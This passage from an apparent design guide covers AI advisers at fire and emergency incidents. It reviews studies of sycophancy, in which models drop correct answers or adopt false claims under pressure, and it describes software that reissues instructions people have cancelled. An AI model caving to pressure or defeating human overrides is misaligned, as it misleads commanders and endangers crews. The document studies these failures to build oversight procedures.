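The AI could sensibly serve as a junior team member who decides nothing but is expected to report dangers, and whose reports somebody has to answer. However, calling the model a junior in its instructions may make it less willing to disagree. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had two copies of one small model rate film reviews and then see each other's ratings. The copy introduced as a "junior trainee" moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the copy introduced as the senior expert did so in 24%. Rating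 film reviews differs greatly from giving safety warnings, and some of those moves may have been improvements. Still, it would be safer for the instructions to call the AI an adviser. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that when models had personal information about the user, those cast as advisers challenged the user more, while those cast as social peers gave way more.

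### How training on approval rewards agreement

Developers train language models partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to give agreement a high score.

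Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. In an idealised version of the training, each answer's probability changes like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. Suppose a model agrees with a commander's false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point more than corrections. Training at β = 1 raises agreement to about 40%, and training at β = 2 raises it to about 65%. If corrections scored one point more instead, training at β = 1 would cut agreement to about 8%.

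To test whether real reward models favor agreement or correction, the researchers took questions that contained a user's false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with the models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training on approval therefore makes a model more sycophantic on some subjects and less so on others, and a fire department can't easily tell which effect to expect on its own questions.

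Seeking approval may not fully explain why models defer to users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added false claims to factual questions and varied who made them. Four leading models followed a claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. Telling the models that the user would never see the answer made little difference to how often they followed the user's claim. On this account, models give too much weight to whatever information they are given. An outdated building record could then sway an AI adviser more than a confident commander does.

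### How often models give way

The closest measurements come from medicine. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had nine models diagnose 1,391 written cases. A simulated patient then insisted on a particular diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. When that diagnosis was wrong, the models adopted it 23% of the time on average, and 32% of the time when it was close to the right one.

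The two best-known commercial models did better on those close calls. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. But both often switched to a third diagnosis that nobody had suggested, so overall Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of these conversations and Luna in 41.5%.

When a patient expressed doubt without naming any disease, the AI models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. After such doubt, one model abandoned 27% of the diagnoses it had rated 5 out of 5 for confidence, and another abandoned 94%. If a commander says "I don't think so" and the AI changes its answer, the commander learns very little about the fire from that change.

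*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated emergency care with nineteen models playing doctors. Each model had the relevant medical guidelines in its instructions, and a simulated patient pressed it for an unnecessary brain scan, antibiotics or opioids over ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never gave in across 75 conversations each, while Mistral-medium-3.1 gave in every time. The patient's tactics made little difference, with fear, persistence and bogus citations each working between 35% and 39% of the time.

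What the patient asked for mattered much more. Models agreed to 44% of requests for scans but only 27% of requests for opioids. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to 52% of those for scans. Peng and colleagues suspect that models resist best when the harm is immediate and vivid. If so, an AI adviser might object firmly to sending a crew into a burning basement but agree to leave a tired crew inside for another ten minutes.

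Other tests found lower rates. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models. When a user challenged a correct medical answer with a false claim, the models gave way 7.0% of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.4% to 14.1%. The odds of giving way were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when the user was a layperson. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, a test of five leading commercial models, found a similar overall rate of 7.1%, but vulnerable people swayed the models more than authority figures did. It is therefore unclear whether a battalion chief would sway an AI adviser more than a recruit would.

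Rankings of models are just as unstable. Claude Sonnet 5 was the hardest of Manoranjan's nine models to sway, yet in experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad it adopted the user's suggested answer 78% of the time, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 5. Half of those suggestions were correct, so many of the changes were improvements. Ping and colleagues found that susceptibility varied more between questions than between models. Departments should therefore test an adviser on the kinds of incident they handle before relying on a published score.

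### Whether newer models do better

Newer models are not reliably better. In Peng and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini gave in 47% of the time, compared with 9% for the older GPT-4.1-nano and 64% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to overly discouraging or dismissive "wet blanket" replies.

The evidence conflicts on whether models are becoming more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) finds that leading models are not. But *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский), a Russian news report, describes Stanford research in which almost half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared over time, while three had grown, including agreeing with the user. None of the tests above that name their models includes this autumn's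 releases, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

A sycophantic adviser can still be useful. In Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 people received AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The AI favoured arguments for what they already leaned towards, but its advice was also informative enough to move them, on average, away from their initial leanings. This result is less reassuring for a command post than for ordinary choices, because a single omitted warning there could kill someone.

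### The cost in stubbornness

When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models not to defer to the user, the models followed both the user and reliable sources less, and larger drops in one came with larger drops in the other. Claude Opus 5, which resisted users well, accepted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A model like that might keep relying on a record showing no basement after a crew leader has reported one.

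Training can have the same side effect. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that older models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27–47% of users' correct corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which rewards better reasoning, accepted 65–80%. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise found that interventions often made models more resistant to pressure by making them less likely to learn from evidence, partly because the two behaviours rely on overlapping parts of the model.

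Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for when questioning an AI helps. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers the model abandons when challenged, and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. A challenge changes accuracy by:

(1 − a)c − ak

The challenge helps only when the model's initial accuracy, a, is below c ÷ (c + k), where c is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects and k is the share of its right answers that it abandons. Lee asked small models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When allowed a long reply, one model corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14% of its right ones, so its break-even point was 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, and the challenge raised it by 5.7 points. When Lee allowed only very short replies, the model corrected 12% of its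 wrong answers and its accuracy did not improve.

An adviser that had the same habits but started out 90% accurate would lose about 8 percentage points at the first challenge. A commander who keeps asking "Are you sure?" could therefore make a good adviser worse. A question that includes a fact, such as "Does that allow for the smoke at the low vents?", is better.

Prompting and longer reasoning don't reliably make an AI question the commander. In Lee's test, telling the model not to change its answers without a reason had no measurable effect, although the test used short replies. In *MedPRESS* (2026), a set of 600 simulated conversations with insistent patients, prompting only partly reduced unsafe agreement. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) found that models built to reason at length often used that reasoning to justify a wrong suggestion from someone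 claiming authority.

A department can work around the problem with ordinary software. The AI makes its assessment before it sees the commander's opinion, and the software keeps that assessment on the screen with the time and the data behind it. If the AI later changes its answer, the screen shows both versions and any new facts that arrived in between. The commander can still reject the first assessment, but a change caused only by pressure is visible.

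### A procedure for objections

The procedure below adapts graded assertion, in which a crew member objects more firmly if nothing changes. The times are only illustrative.

| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Trigger** | An order conflicts with a reading or record about a hazard on the department's short list of threats to life. Preferring a different tactic is not enough. |
| **Recipient** | The commander and the officer supervising the AI. If the danger is immediate, the crew and its supervisor receive a warning at the same time. |
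| **Content** | The order in question, the evidence and its age, what nobody has confirmed, one alternative, and a time to reply by. |
| **Repetition** | Once, if nobody has replied after 60 seconds. After that, only if the evidence gets worse. |
| **Closure** | The commander changes the order, or keeps it and gives a reason. The AI cannot withdraw the objection itself. |
| **Referral** | The safety officer receives the objection if the repeat goes unanswered or the commander keeps the order. |

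Suppose a commander orders Engine 5 into a burning garage. The AI's objection might read:

> Engine 5 is about to enter the garage. The owner's inventory from March lists six acetylene cylinders on the north wall. The drone measured 180°C on that wall at 14:31. Nobody has confirmed that the cylinders are still there. The crew could cool the wall from outside first. Please reply by 14:33.

This way, the commander knows that the heat reading is fresh and the inventory is months old, which is more useful than "I'm 85% confident". The message should include a percentage only if the department has tested such percentages on similar warnings.

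The commander might answer, "The owner says they moved the cylinders last week." That is a new fact and a good reason to go in, so the AI should record it without arguing. If the commander answers only "I know that garage, it's fine", the AI should keep the disagreement visible by replying, "Understood, but the cylinders remain unconfirmed." *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (2026), a study of models under pressure in medical conversations, suggests that whether a reply takes the form "Yes, but..." or "Yes, and..." may predict sycophancy better than any specific phrase does.

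Commanders shouldn't send an objection back to be reworded, either. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared reports written by AI teams with and without an AI manager that could demand revisions. The managed teams used 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", and each revision was associated with a small drop in clarity. The managers improved quality only when they could verify the work. A commander who can't see the north wall can't verify a warning about it, so sending the warning back would probably just make it vaguer.

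### Going past the commander to the safety officer

The last stage of the procedure is the most contentious. The main argument for it is that the commander may never have read the objection. Someone listening to three radio channels can easily miss a message, and may miss a second one on the same screen too. The safety officer has fewer competing tasks, already has the job of stopping unsafe acts, and may be able to look at the garage. Human crews can also go to the safety officer when a commander doesn't answer them, and the FEMA rules described earlier allow information, though not orders, to pass outside the chain of command.

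Sycophancy strengthens the case for referring the AI's objections to the safety officer, since an objection that depends on the commander's agreement is weakest when the commander is confidently wrong. A fixed rule in the software should send the referral, because a language model that has just given way to the commander can't be relied on to decide that the safety officer needs to know.

There are also serious arguments against referring the AI's rejected objections to the safety officer. The commander may know things the AI doesn't, perhaps because the answer went out by radio and nobody typed it in. Each mistaken referral takes up the safety officer's time. Worse, a commander who knows that every rejected objection is logged and sent to a colleague may start accepting weak ones to avoid scrutiny, which would give the AI an influence over tactics that nobody intended. There may also be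 no safety officer to tell in the first ten minutes.

These drawbacks depend mostly on how often referral happens. If only four or five threats to life trigger a referral, a commander might see one a month, and it would be worth having. If every tactical disagreement triggers one, the safety officer will soon ignore them. The referral should include the commander's reason and reach the commander at the same moment, so that it doesn't look like a secret report. It should not include instructions. If there is no safety officer, it can go to the next most senior officer at the scene or to a dispatcher who can radio the commander.

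This judgement is based on how human teams handle objections, not on trials of AI referrals. A department should rehearse the arrangement and be ready to drop it.

### Why most warnings will be false

As with the roof-collapse warnings described earlier, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose it makes 1,000 checks during a month of fires, and 10 of them involve a real danger. If it catches 85% of the dangers and wrongly flags 3% of the other 990 checks, it will give 8.5 true warnings and 29.7 false ones on average. Its positive predictive value, the share of its warnings that are right, is therefore only 22%.

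| Version of the monitor | True warnings | False warnings | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 8.5 | 29.7 | 22% |
| Catches all 10 dangers | 10 | 29.7 | 25% |
| Wrongly flags 1.5% instead of 3% | 8.5 | 14.9 | 36% |
| Wrongly flags 1.5%, but catches only 70% | 7 | 14.9 | 32% |
| Original monitor, where 100 checks in 1,000 are dangerous | 85 | 27 | 76% |

Halving the false flags raises the monitor's credibility far more than catching every danger would, although almost two in three warnings are still false. But if the vendor halves them simply by making the monitor less sensitive, the monitor also misses twice as many dangers, three instead of 1.5, as the fourth row shows. The largest gain comes from using the same monitor only where danger is more common, for instance with crews working directly above a fire.

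A warning that is probably false can still be worth obeying. With the original monitor, a team that withdraws at every warning makes 29.7 needless withdrawals and 8.5 necessary ones. This is worthwhile if staying in real danger is more than about 3.5 times as bad as withdrawing needlessly.

The department should set this ratio itself, because otherwise the AI will use one that nobody chose. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of medical emergencies and raised false alarms in about 10% of other cases. The other models they compared it with caught 94–100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. All the models, including the one that reportedly powered the service, were good at ranking cases by urgency, so Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the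 difference to how each model weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary hospital visits.

When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, that model caught roughly 50% more emergencies without more false alarms. Most capable models shifted in the direction requested, though the Claude models shifted less than instructed. A department could state its own ratio, but would have to measure the result. In the test, about one case in nine was an emergency. If one check in 100 involved a real danger, a false-alarm rate of 12% would produce about 119 false warnings per 1,000 checks and at most ten real ones.

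### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after hearing many that didn't matter. Researchers have studied it most in hospitals. In 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues reported more than 2.5 million monitor alarms in one month in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms they reviewed, they judged about 89% false. In 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues reported a study of video recordings from a children's hospital. They found that nurses responded more slowly to an alarm when they had heard more unimportant ones in the previous two hours.

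The nurses may have been busier in those hours, so the second study doesn't prove that the alarms slowed them down. But its result fits the alarm experiment with students described earlier.

A fire crew hears far fewer alarms than an intensive care nurse, so it is more likely to distrust them than to be exhausted by them. If the monitor above gives 38 warnings a month across a whole department, a captain may hear three or four, all of them false. Telling captains in advance that about one warning in five is real, and why they should leave anyway, might prevent them from concluding that the monitor is broken. Telling crews afterwards what set off each alarm would also help, since a real hot spot that cooled by itself is a very different false alarm from a faulty sensor.

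### When silence sounds like an all-clear

The monitor in the example gives no warning in roughly 962 checks, including 1.5 of the 10 in which there is danger. When it gives no warning, the chance of danger is therefore about 1 in 640, compared with 1 in 100 before the check. The lack of a warning is evidence of safety, and crews can reasonably find it reassuring.

It is a mistake to take a monitor's silence as reassurance about dangers it doesn't measure. The lack of a heat alarm, for example, is weak evidence that a floor will hold. Silence can also mean that a sensor has failed, or that the AI has dropped an objection because the commander disagreed.

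The reassurance can also lead people to stop looking for dangers. Suppose a crew's own checks would catch 60% of dangers, and that the crew's misses are independent of the monitor's. Together they would miss, on average, 0.6 of the 10 dangers. If the crew stopped checking, the monitor alone would miss 1.5, which is still fewer than the four the crew would miss without it. The monitor should therefore stay, and the crew should keep checking.

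The easiest remedy is a permanent notice of what the AI isn't monitoring, such as "Floor strength not monitored". The notice is accurate, but people stop reading notices that never change. Manoranjan and colleagues cite research in which warnings about sycophancy changed how people saw an AI without reducing its influence on them, and a permanent notice could easily fail in the same way.

An alert that appears when something changes is more likely to get a response, especially if it includes an action to take: "Lost Engine 5's air reading at 14:12. Ask for it by radio." But it can't cover hazards the system never measured, and it won't appear if the whole system has crashed. A short status message every ten minutes solves the second problem, because a missing message is a warning, but it adds to radio traffic or screen clutter.

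Giving each hazard the AI doesn't watch to a named person is the most dependable of these remedies, and it takes the most effort. At the briefing, the commander might say, "The AI is watching heat and air. Captain Lee, you have the floors. Report every ten minutes." The reports then continue whether or not the AI is working. The screen should support this with a message such as "No heat warning since 14:20; floors: Captain Lee", which takes up hardly more space than "all clear". It should never show the words "all clear" or a green light.

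## Setting who can override and who can stop

When someone objects to a commander's decision, the decision stands until somebody answers the objection. But when a wall is about to fall on a crew, someone has to be able to stop the work first and discuss it afterwards.

An override replaces one instruction with another, while a stop only halts an activity. An officer who sees the east wall of a burning warehouse bulging knows enough to stop work along it. To send the crew to the loading dock instead, the officer would also need to know that the dock is safe and that the crew isn't needed more elsewhere. A service can therefore let several people stop work but keep overrides for the commander and the crews' own supervisors.

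### The safety officer's emergency authority

In the Incident Command System, the safety officer is the main person with the power to stop unsafe acts. Under the *Fireline Handbook*, a manual for US wildland firefighters, the safety officer normally corrects them through the regular line of authority, but may step in directly when the danger is immediate. FEMA leaves ultimate responsibility for safety with the commander and the supervisors at each level.

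Safety officers usually get their power to stop work from the commander, according to *Ask an Expert* by the emergency-management firm EMSI. Most stops cover one task, and safety officers nearly always talk to the task's supervisor first. The commander may already know about the danger and have accepted it, perhaps to reach someone who is trapped. Most commanders want to hear about any stop at once. EMSI recommends that safety officers ask at their first briefing how far their authority goes, because no law defines it on most incidents.

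Hazardous-materials incidents are an exception. Under federal rule 29 CFR 1910.120(q)(3), the US workplace safety regulator OSHA (2020) requires the person in charge to designate a safety official who knows the operations under way. When this official judges that activities are immediately dangerous to life or health, or involve imminent danger, the official "shall have the authority to alter, suspend, or terminate those activities" and "shall immediately inform the individual in charge of the ICS" of what must be done to correct the hazard.

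The word "alter" gives the official slightly more than the power to stop work. An official who finds firefighters too close to a leaking tank could make them work from further back. The trade magazine ISHN describes this as authority to "override" the commander's decisions, but the rule doesn't use that word. The authority covers only the dangerous activities, so the official can't replace the commander's plan for the whole incident. The paragraph also doesn't specify who may restart the work, so a department has to decide that itself.

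### Whether an AI should be able to stop work

On any ordinary reading, OSHA's safety official is a person. A department could still let software halt some activities on the commander's advance instructions.

The case for letting software issue a stop rests on its speed and on how much it can watch at once. A safety officer can look at one wall at a time, while software could compare the tilt of four walls, the temperature on three floors and the position of every crew each second. It could also issue a stop without waiting for a gap in radio traffic.

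But stopping can be dangerous. Like the earlier warning to a crew guarding a staircase, a stop can protect one crew while exposing another. It can also turn rescuers back just before they reach someone.

False stops make this worse. With the monitor in the earlier example, obeying every warning was worthwhile if staying in real danger was more than about 3.5 times as bad as withdrawing needlessly. If one needless withdrawal in 20 strands somebody, and that is 50 times as bad as an ordinary one, the average needless withdrawal becomes 3.45 times as harmful and the break-even ratio rises to about 12. Crews who have left a building for nothing several times may also stay put when the danger is real.

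In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) rank software interventions by how forceful they are: displaying information, highlighting it, recommending something, interrupting, imposing a "hard stop" and taking over. They advise designers to use force sparingly, because a forceful intervention that is wrong can badly degrade people's performance. Their advice is based on a review of 120 articles and feedback from 21 practitioners, and they accept that it still needs testing in practice.

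It is safer for software to hold back a crew that hasn't gone in than to order out one already inside. A 30-second pause at the door gives the safety officer time to look, although it also delays a rescue. For most dangers, the AI should ask the safety officer to stop the work, but some dangers leave no time to ask. People in aviation have spent decades working out what to do in such cases.

### The Überlingen collision

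On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and estimates how long until they are closest. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that, at that height, TCAS warns of traffic about 48 seconds before the closest point and orders a climb or descent at about 35 seconds. The two aircraft's computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

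A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, and he was covering two workstations alone. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance staff had switched off the visual conflict alert on his radar, and he didn't know. His main phone lines were down and the backup was faulty, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision couldn't get through to warn him. Meanwhile, a delayed Airbus on another frequency took up most of the Zurich controller's attention.

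| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew is already starting down. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot remarks, "It says: climb." The pilot in command replies, "He is guiding us down." |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend. |
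| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller doesn't notice the message. |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot points this out again. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. |

The FAA concludes that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's instruction might also have worked. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they collided, so it would probably have passed under the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS.

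An authority gradient probably contributed. The copilot had no official duties on that flight, and the pilot in command was an instructor. The copilot questioned the descent twice, but BFU found that he couldn't get anyone to listen. He reported the machine's instruction without stating that they had to climb, much like the flight engineer at Tenerife, who only asked a question. The crew had also already acted on the controller's order, which came seven seconds before the machine's.

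Both crews were following their training. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews to obey TCAS even against the controller. DW's *Contradictions in flight rules put passengers at risk* reports that Russian officials gave a third version, insisting that their pilots were expected to weigh both orders and then decide. That was the least practical of the three because the crews had only 36 seconds left.

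A near-collision in January 2001 had been a warning. A Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's TCAS then ordered a climb, but the crew followed the controller. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own TCAS had ordered. The 747's crew avoided a collision by diving so abruptly that nine people were seriously injured.

### The rule that followed

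In March 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, adopted stronger rules requiring pilots to follow TCAS orders and never manoeuvre against them. The rules took effect that November. *Resolution advisories* (2025), a page by the Swiss aviation regulator BAZL, confirms that pilots must still obey the system immediately, even when air traffic control instructs otherwise.

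UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British regulator's text of the rule, forbids controllers to try to change an aircraft's path after its pilot reports a TCAS order. The controller is also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre. The pilot must deviate as little as possible, report "clear of conflict" and promptly return to the controller's last instruction.

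The controller's instructions always take precedence unless TCAS, the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, has ordered a manoeuvre, according to Drozdowski in *ACAS Bulletin 19*. A TCAS warning of nearby traffic gives pilots no reason to manoeuvre, according to EATMP's *Inappropriate Response to RAs Seriously Degrades ACAS Safety Benefits* (2002), a European safety chart. BFU also recommended an exception for pilots who would endanger their aircraft by obeying a TCAS order.

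Pilots haven't followed the rule reliably, even though it is clear. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used European radar data from nine million flight hours and classed only 38% of TCAS orders as followed. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from pilots' and controllers' federations, says the aircraft moved in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Responses improved markedly after 12 seconds, but pilots were still flying almost a third of the orders incorrectly. FlightGlobal reports that about half of pilots given a plain "climb" or "descend" didn't reach the required rate, even with a generous margin.

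Radar can't show why pilots responded as they did, and the study wasn't designed to measure how much danger their responses caused. Still, these are professional crews working under a simple rule that has existed for years, so a fire department that introduces an automatic evacuation signal with only a memo should expect worse compliance.

### Which incident decisions are similar

Four features made it reasonable to give TCAS priority. Its task is narrow, because it orders only vertical movements to avoid a collision. It coordinates its advice between aircraft, so two crews who both obey move apart. It had been through years of testing, with evaluations in the United States, Europe and Japan and several revisions to reduce needless alerts and disruption. Its orders also leave crews only seconds to act, which is too little time to compare two opinions.

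A needless TCAS order also does little harm, because the aircraft typically climbs or descends only 300 to 500 feet before the crew returns to its old course. Leaving a burning building needlessly can do far more harm.

Few decisions at an incident share all these features:

| Decision | Similar to TCAS | Different from TCAS | Who should have priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a drone away from an approaching helicopter | Narrow task, seconds to act, usually little harm if mistaken | Coordination works only if both aircraft share their positions | Software, once tested |
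| Leave the area under a failing roof | Narrow task, seconds to act | Little testing; leaving may expose another crew | An evacuation signal the commander has approved in advance |
| Withdraw a crew that is low on air | Narrow task, readings easy to test | Usually minutes to act; the crew knows its own route out | The crew's officer |
| Send a crew into a basement | Sometimes seconds to act | Several aims to balance, often no agreed right answer | The commander |
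| Evacuate a district | Very little | Many agencies, and usually time to compare advice | The commanders, jointly |

The roof signal is the hardest case. It resembles TCAS only if it is coordinated, so the software has to track which crews depend on each other. If a hose crew is protecting the stairs for a search crew, both need the signal, and the hose crew may have to leave last. A department that can't track its crews well enough for this should send a warning and let the officers decide.

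### When crews can't override the machine

Boeing's 737 MAX is the opposite case. Jalaeian and colleagues describe how its automation kept pushing the nose down despite the pilots' persistent efforts to override it. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The software responsible, MCAS, also had a narrow task and acted within seconds, so those features can't be enough. But it relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings on both flights, and it started again after the pilots had countered it. The manuals didn't mention it at the time of the first crash. Pilots had switches that cut power to the motor it used, and the second crew used them, but then couldn't turn the heavily loaded manual wheel far enough to recover.

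Jalaeian and colleagues conclude that people must always be able to take full control of an automated system. TCAS traditionally allows this because it only gives pilots instructions, whereas MCAS moved the controls itself. TCAS instructions take priority over the controller's, but the pilot still flies the aircraft and can refuse a manoeuvre that would be dangerous.

An AI that only gives instructions at a fire can still defeat an override by repeating them. Suppose the Operations chief cancels an instruction sending Engine 3 to the north stairwell. Ten seconds later, the software recalculates, reaches the same answer and sends the instruction again. After the third cancellation, the chief may give up or miss one. An overridden instruction should therefore stay cancelled until a person lifts the cancellation, even if the software still calculates that the instruction is best. A firefighter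 wearing thick gloves should also be able to override an instruction without having to find a menu.

### An override procedure

The procedure below assumes that the AI may send crews instructions that a supervisor has approved, and that the commander has authorised one automatic evacuation signal. Nobody has to follow an unapproved recommendation, so it needs no override.

| Situation | Who may act | Words on the radio |
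|---|---|---|
| An instruction on crews' screens is wrong | The commander or the crew's own supervisor | "Override. Engine 3, ignore the screen. Stay in the south corridor." |
| Work has become immediately dangerous | The safety officer, or any officer for their own crew | "Stop. Ladder 2, stop cutting. The roof is sagging." |
| The evacuation signal sounds | Every crew that receives it | "Engine 3 leaving, roof signal." |
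| Obeying the signal would be more dangerous | The crew's officer | "Engine 3 unable. Fire on the stairs. Staying by the window." |
| The danger has passed | The commander, after the safety officer has checked | "Roof signal ended. Engine 3, stand by for a new assignment." |

These phrases are modeled on the ones pilots use. In *RTF Phraseology associated with TCAS RAs*, a pilot reports "TCAS RA", the controller replies "Roger" without arguing, and the pilot later reports "clear of conflict". "Override" and "stop" should have no other use on the radio, so that nobody mistakes them for part of a discussion.

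To preserve unity of command, a spoken order from a crew's own supervisor overrides any on-screen instruction except the evacuation signal. The supervisor's order then replaces the overridden instruction on the crew's screen. Each crew repeats the order back by name, and the supervisor treats silence as a sign that the crew hasn't heard. Before the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported its descent, but the controller didn't take it in.

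While an evacuation signal is sounding, nobody may order a crew to stay. Crews called back while others leave could end up relying on people who have gone. The commander still has authority over the software, having authorised the signal and being able to turn it off at any time before it sounds. The signal should appear at the command post at the moment it sounds. BFU recommended a similar automatic link to air traffic controllers, who otherwise depend on hearing the pilot's report.

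**How authority returns.** Crews should wait for a new assignment instead of resuming the old one, because the building may have changed a great deal. A pilot, by contrast, goes back to the controller's last instruction because the sky hasn't changed. For a safety officer's stop, the workplace rules at NIST, the US standards institute, are a useful model. If a manager confirms an imminent danger, work can't restart until someone has reviewed the hazard. At a fire, the safety officer might check the wall and the commander release the crew within two minutes. Some departments may want to require the safety officer's agreement before a restart, since a commander who can lift a stop alone can make it meaningless. A crew that still thinks the work is unsafe can use a turn-down.

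The log should record the AI's output, the commander's response, who overrode or stopped the work and why, when each crew acknowledged, and when normal authority returned. It should also include any "unable" replies, because they show where the signal would have sent crews into danger. The BFU recommended recording background speech at controllers' desks, as cockpit microphones do for pilots. Similar recordings at a command post would capture objections that nobody typed in, though staff may speak less freely if they fear discipline.

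### When the AI or its link fails

At Zurich, the missing conflict alert was especially dangerous because the controller didn't know it was missing. Written notices about the maintenance didn't explain how it would affect the equipment. An audible alert did go off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. BFU recommended a clear indication whenever the alert is unavailable, and an audible warning that continues until the controller acknowledges it.

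A fallback procedure for an AI adviser could run as follows:

1. The screen shows the failure, and a tone sounds until someone acknowledges it. A separate device has to do this, since a crashed system can't announce its own crash.
2. The officer supervising the AI tells everyone what they have lost: "Adviser down at 14:12. No roof signal. No air readings."
3. Orders from people remain in force, and so does an evacuation signal that has already sounded. Recommendations that nobody has approved expire.
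4. The commander gives each lost check to a named person. If nobody can watch the roof, crews leave the area beneath it.
5. When the link returns, the AI only displays information until the supervising officer has compared its map with the crews' reported positions. The officer then announces which functions are working again.

The fourth step can disrupt the operation. If a commander sent crews under a weak roof only because the AI was watching it, losing the AI may end the attack on the fire. It is better to learn this during planning, when the department can still add a lookout.

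The announcements are a small addition to existing practice. The *Fireline Handbook* already requires the incident commander to make sure that dispatch and everyone on the incident hear about a transfer of command. A change in what the AI is doing affects fewer people, but the crews relying on it have just as much need to hear about the change.

### When two agencies' AI systems disagree

Suppose a tanker is leaking chlorine in a rail yard. The fire department's AI forecasts that the gas will drift north, while the police department's AI forecasts that it will drift east and recommends evacuating residents along the north road. If each agency follows its own system, firefighters may be clearing the north side while police direct families into it.

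This is the Überlingen problem without the coordination between machines. Two TCAS units choose opposite directions because they follow a common standard, but two AI systems from different vendors may not exchange any information, and there is no reason to rank either above the other.

Command rules determine who decides, but not which forecast is right. Under FEMA's guidance, agencies keep authority over their own staff when they work together on safety. At a chemical leak like this one, OSHA's rule also requires the person in charge to coordinate responders and their communications, with help from each employer's senior official. The person in charge should settle the conflict, except under Unified Command, where the commanders decide together.

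The commanders should first compare the data behind the forecasts, because the two systems' stated confidence levels may not be comparable. The police system might be using a wind reading from an airport 15 kilometres away, while the fire department's sensor is in the rail yard. If so, the commanders can choose in seconds. They shouldn't split the difference, since neither system's evidence would support a north-easterly forecast.

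If the data don't settle the matter, the commanders can look for an action that is safe under both forecasts. Here they might send people south or west, and tell those who would have to cross the yard to stay indoors with the windows shut. This may be slower than using the north road, but it doesn't depend on guessing which AI is right.

Agencies that often work together can agree on defaults beforehand. The fire department's system could take priority on where the gas is going, and the police department's on which roads are open. Each default should favor the agency with better data on that subject, and either commander should be able to depart from it by giving a reason. Both agencies then override any conflicting messages on their own screens and broadcast the same instruction: "North road closed. Send everyone south."

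## Rehearsing with wrong advice and auditing real incidents

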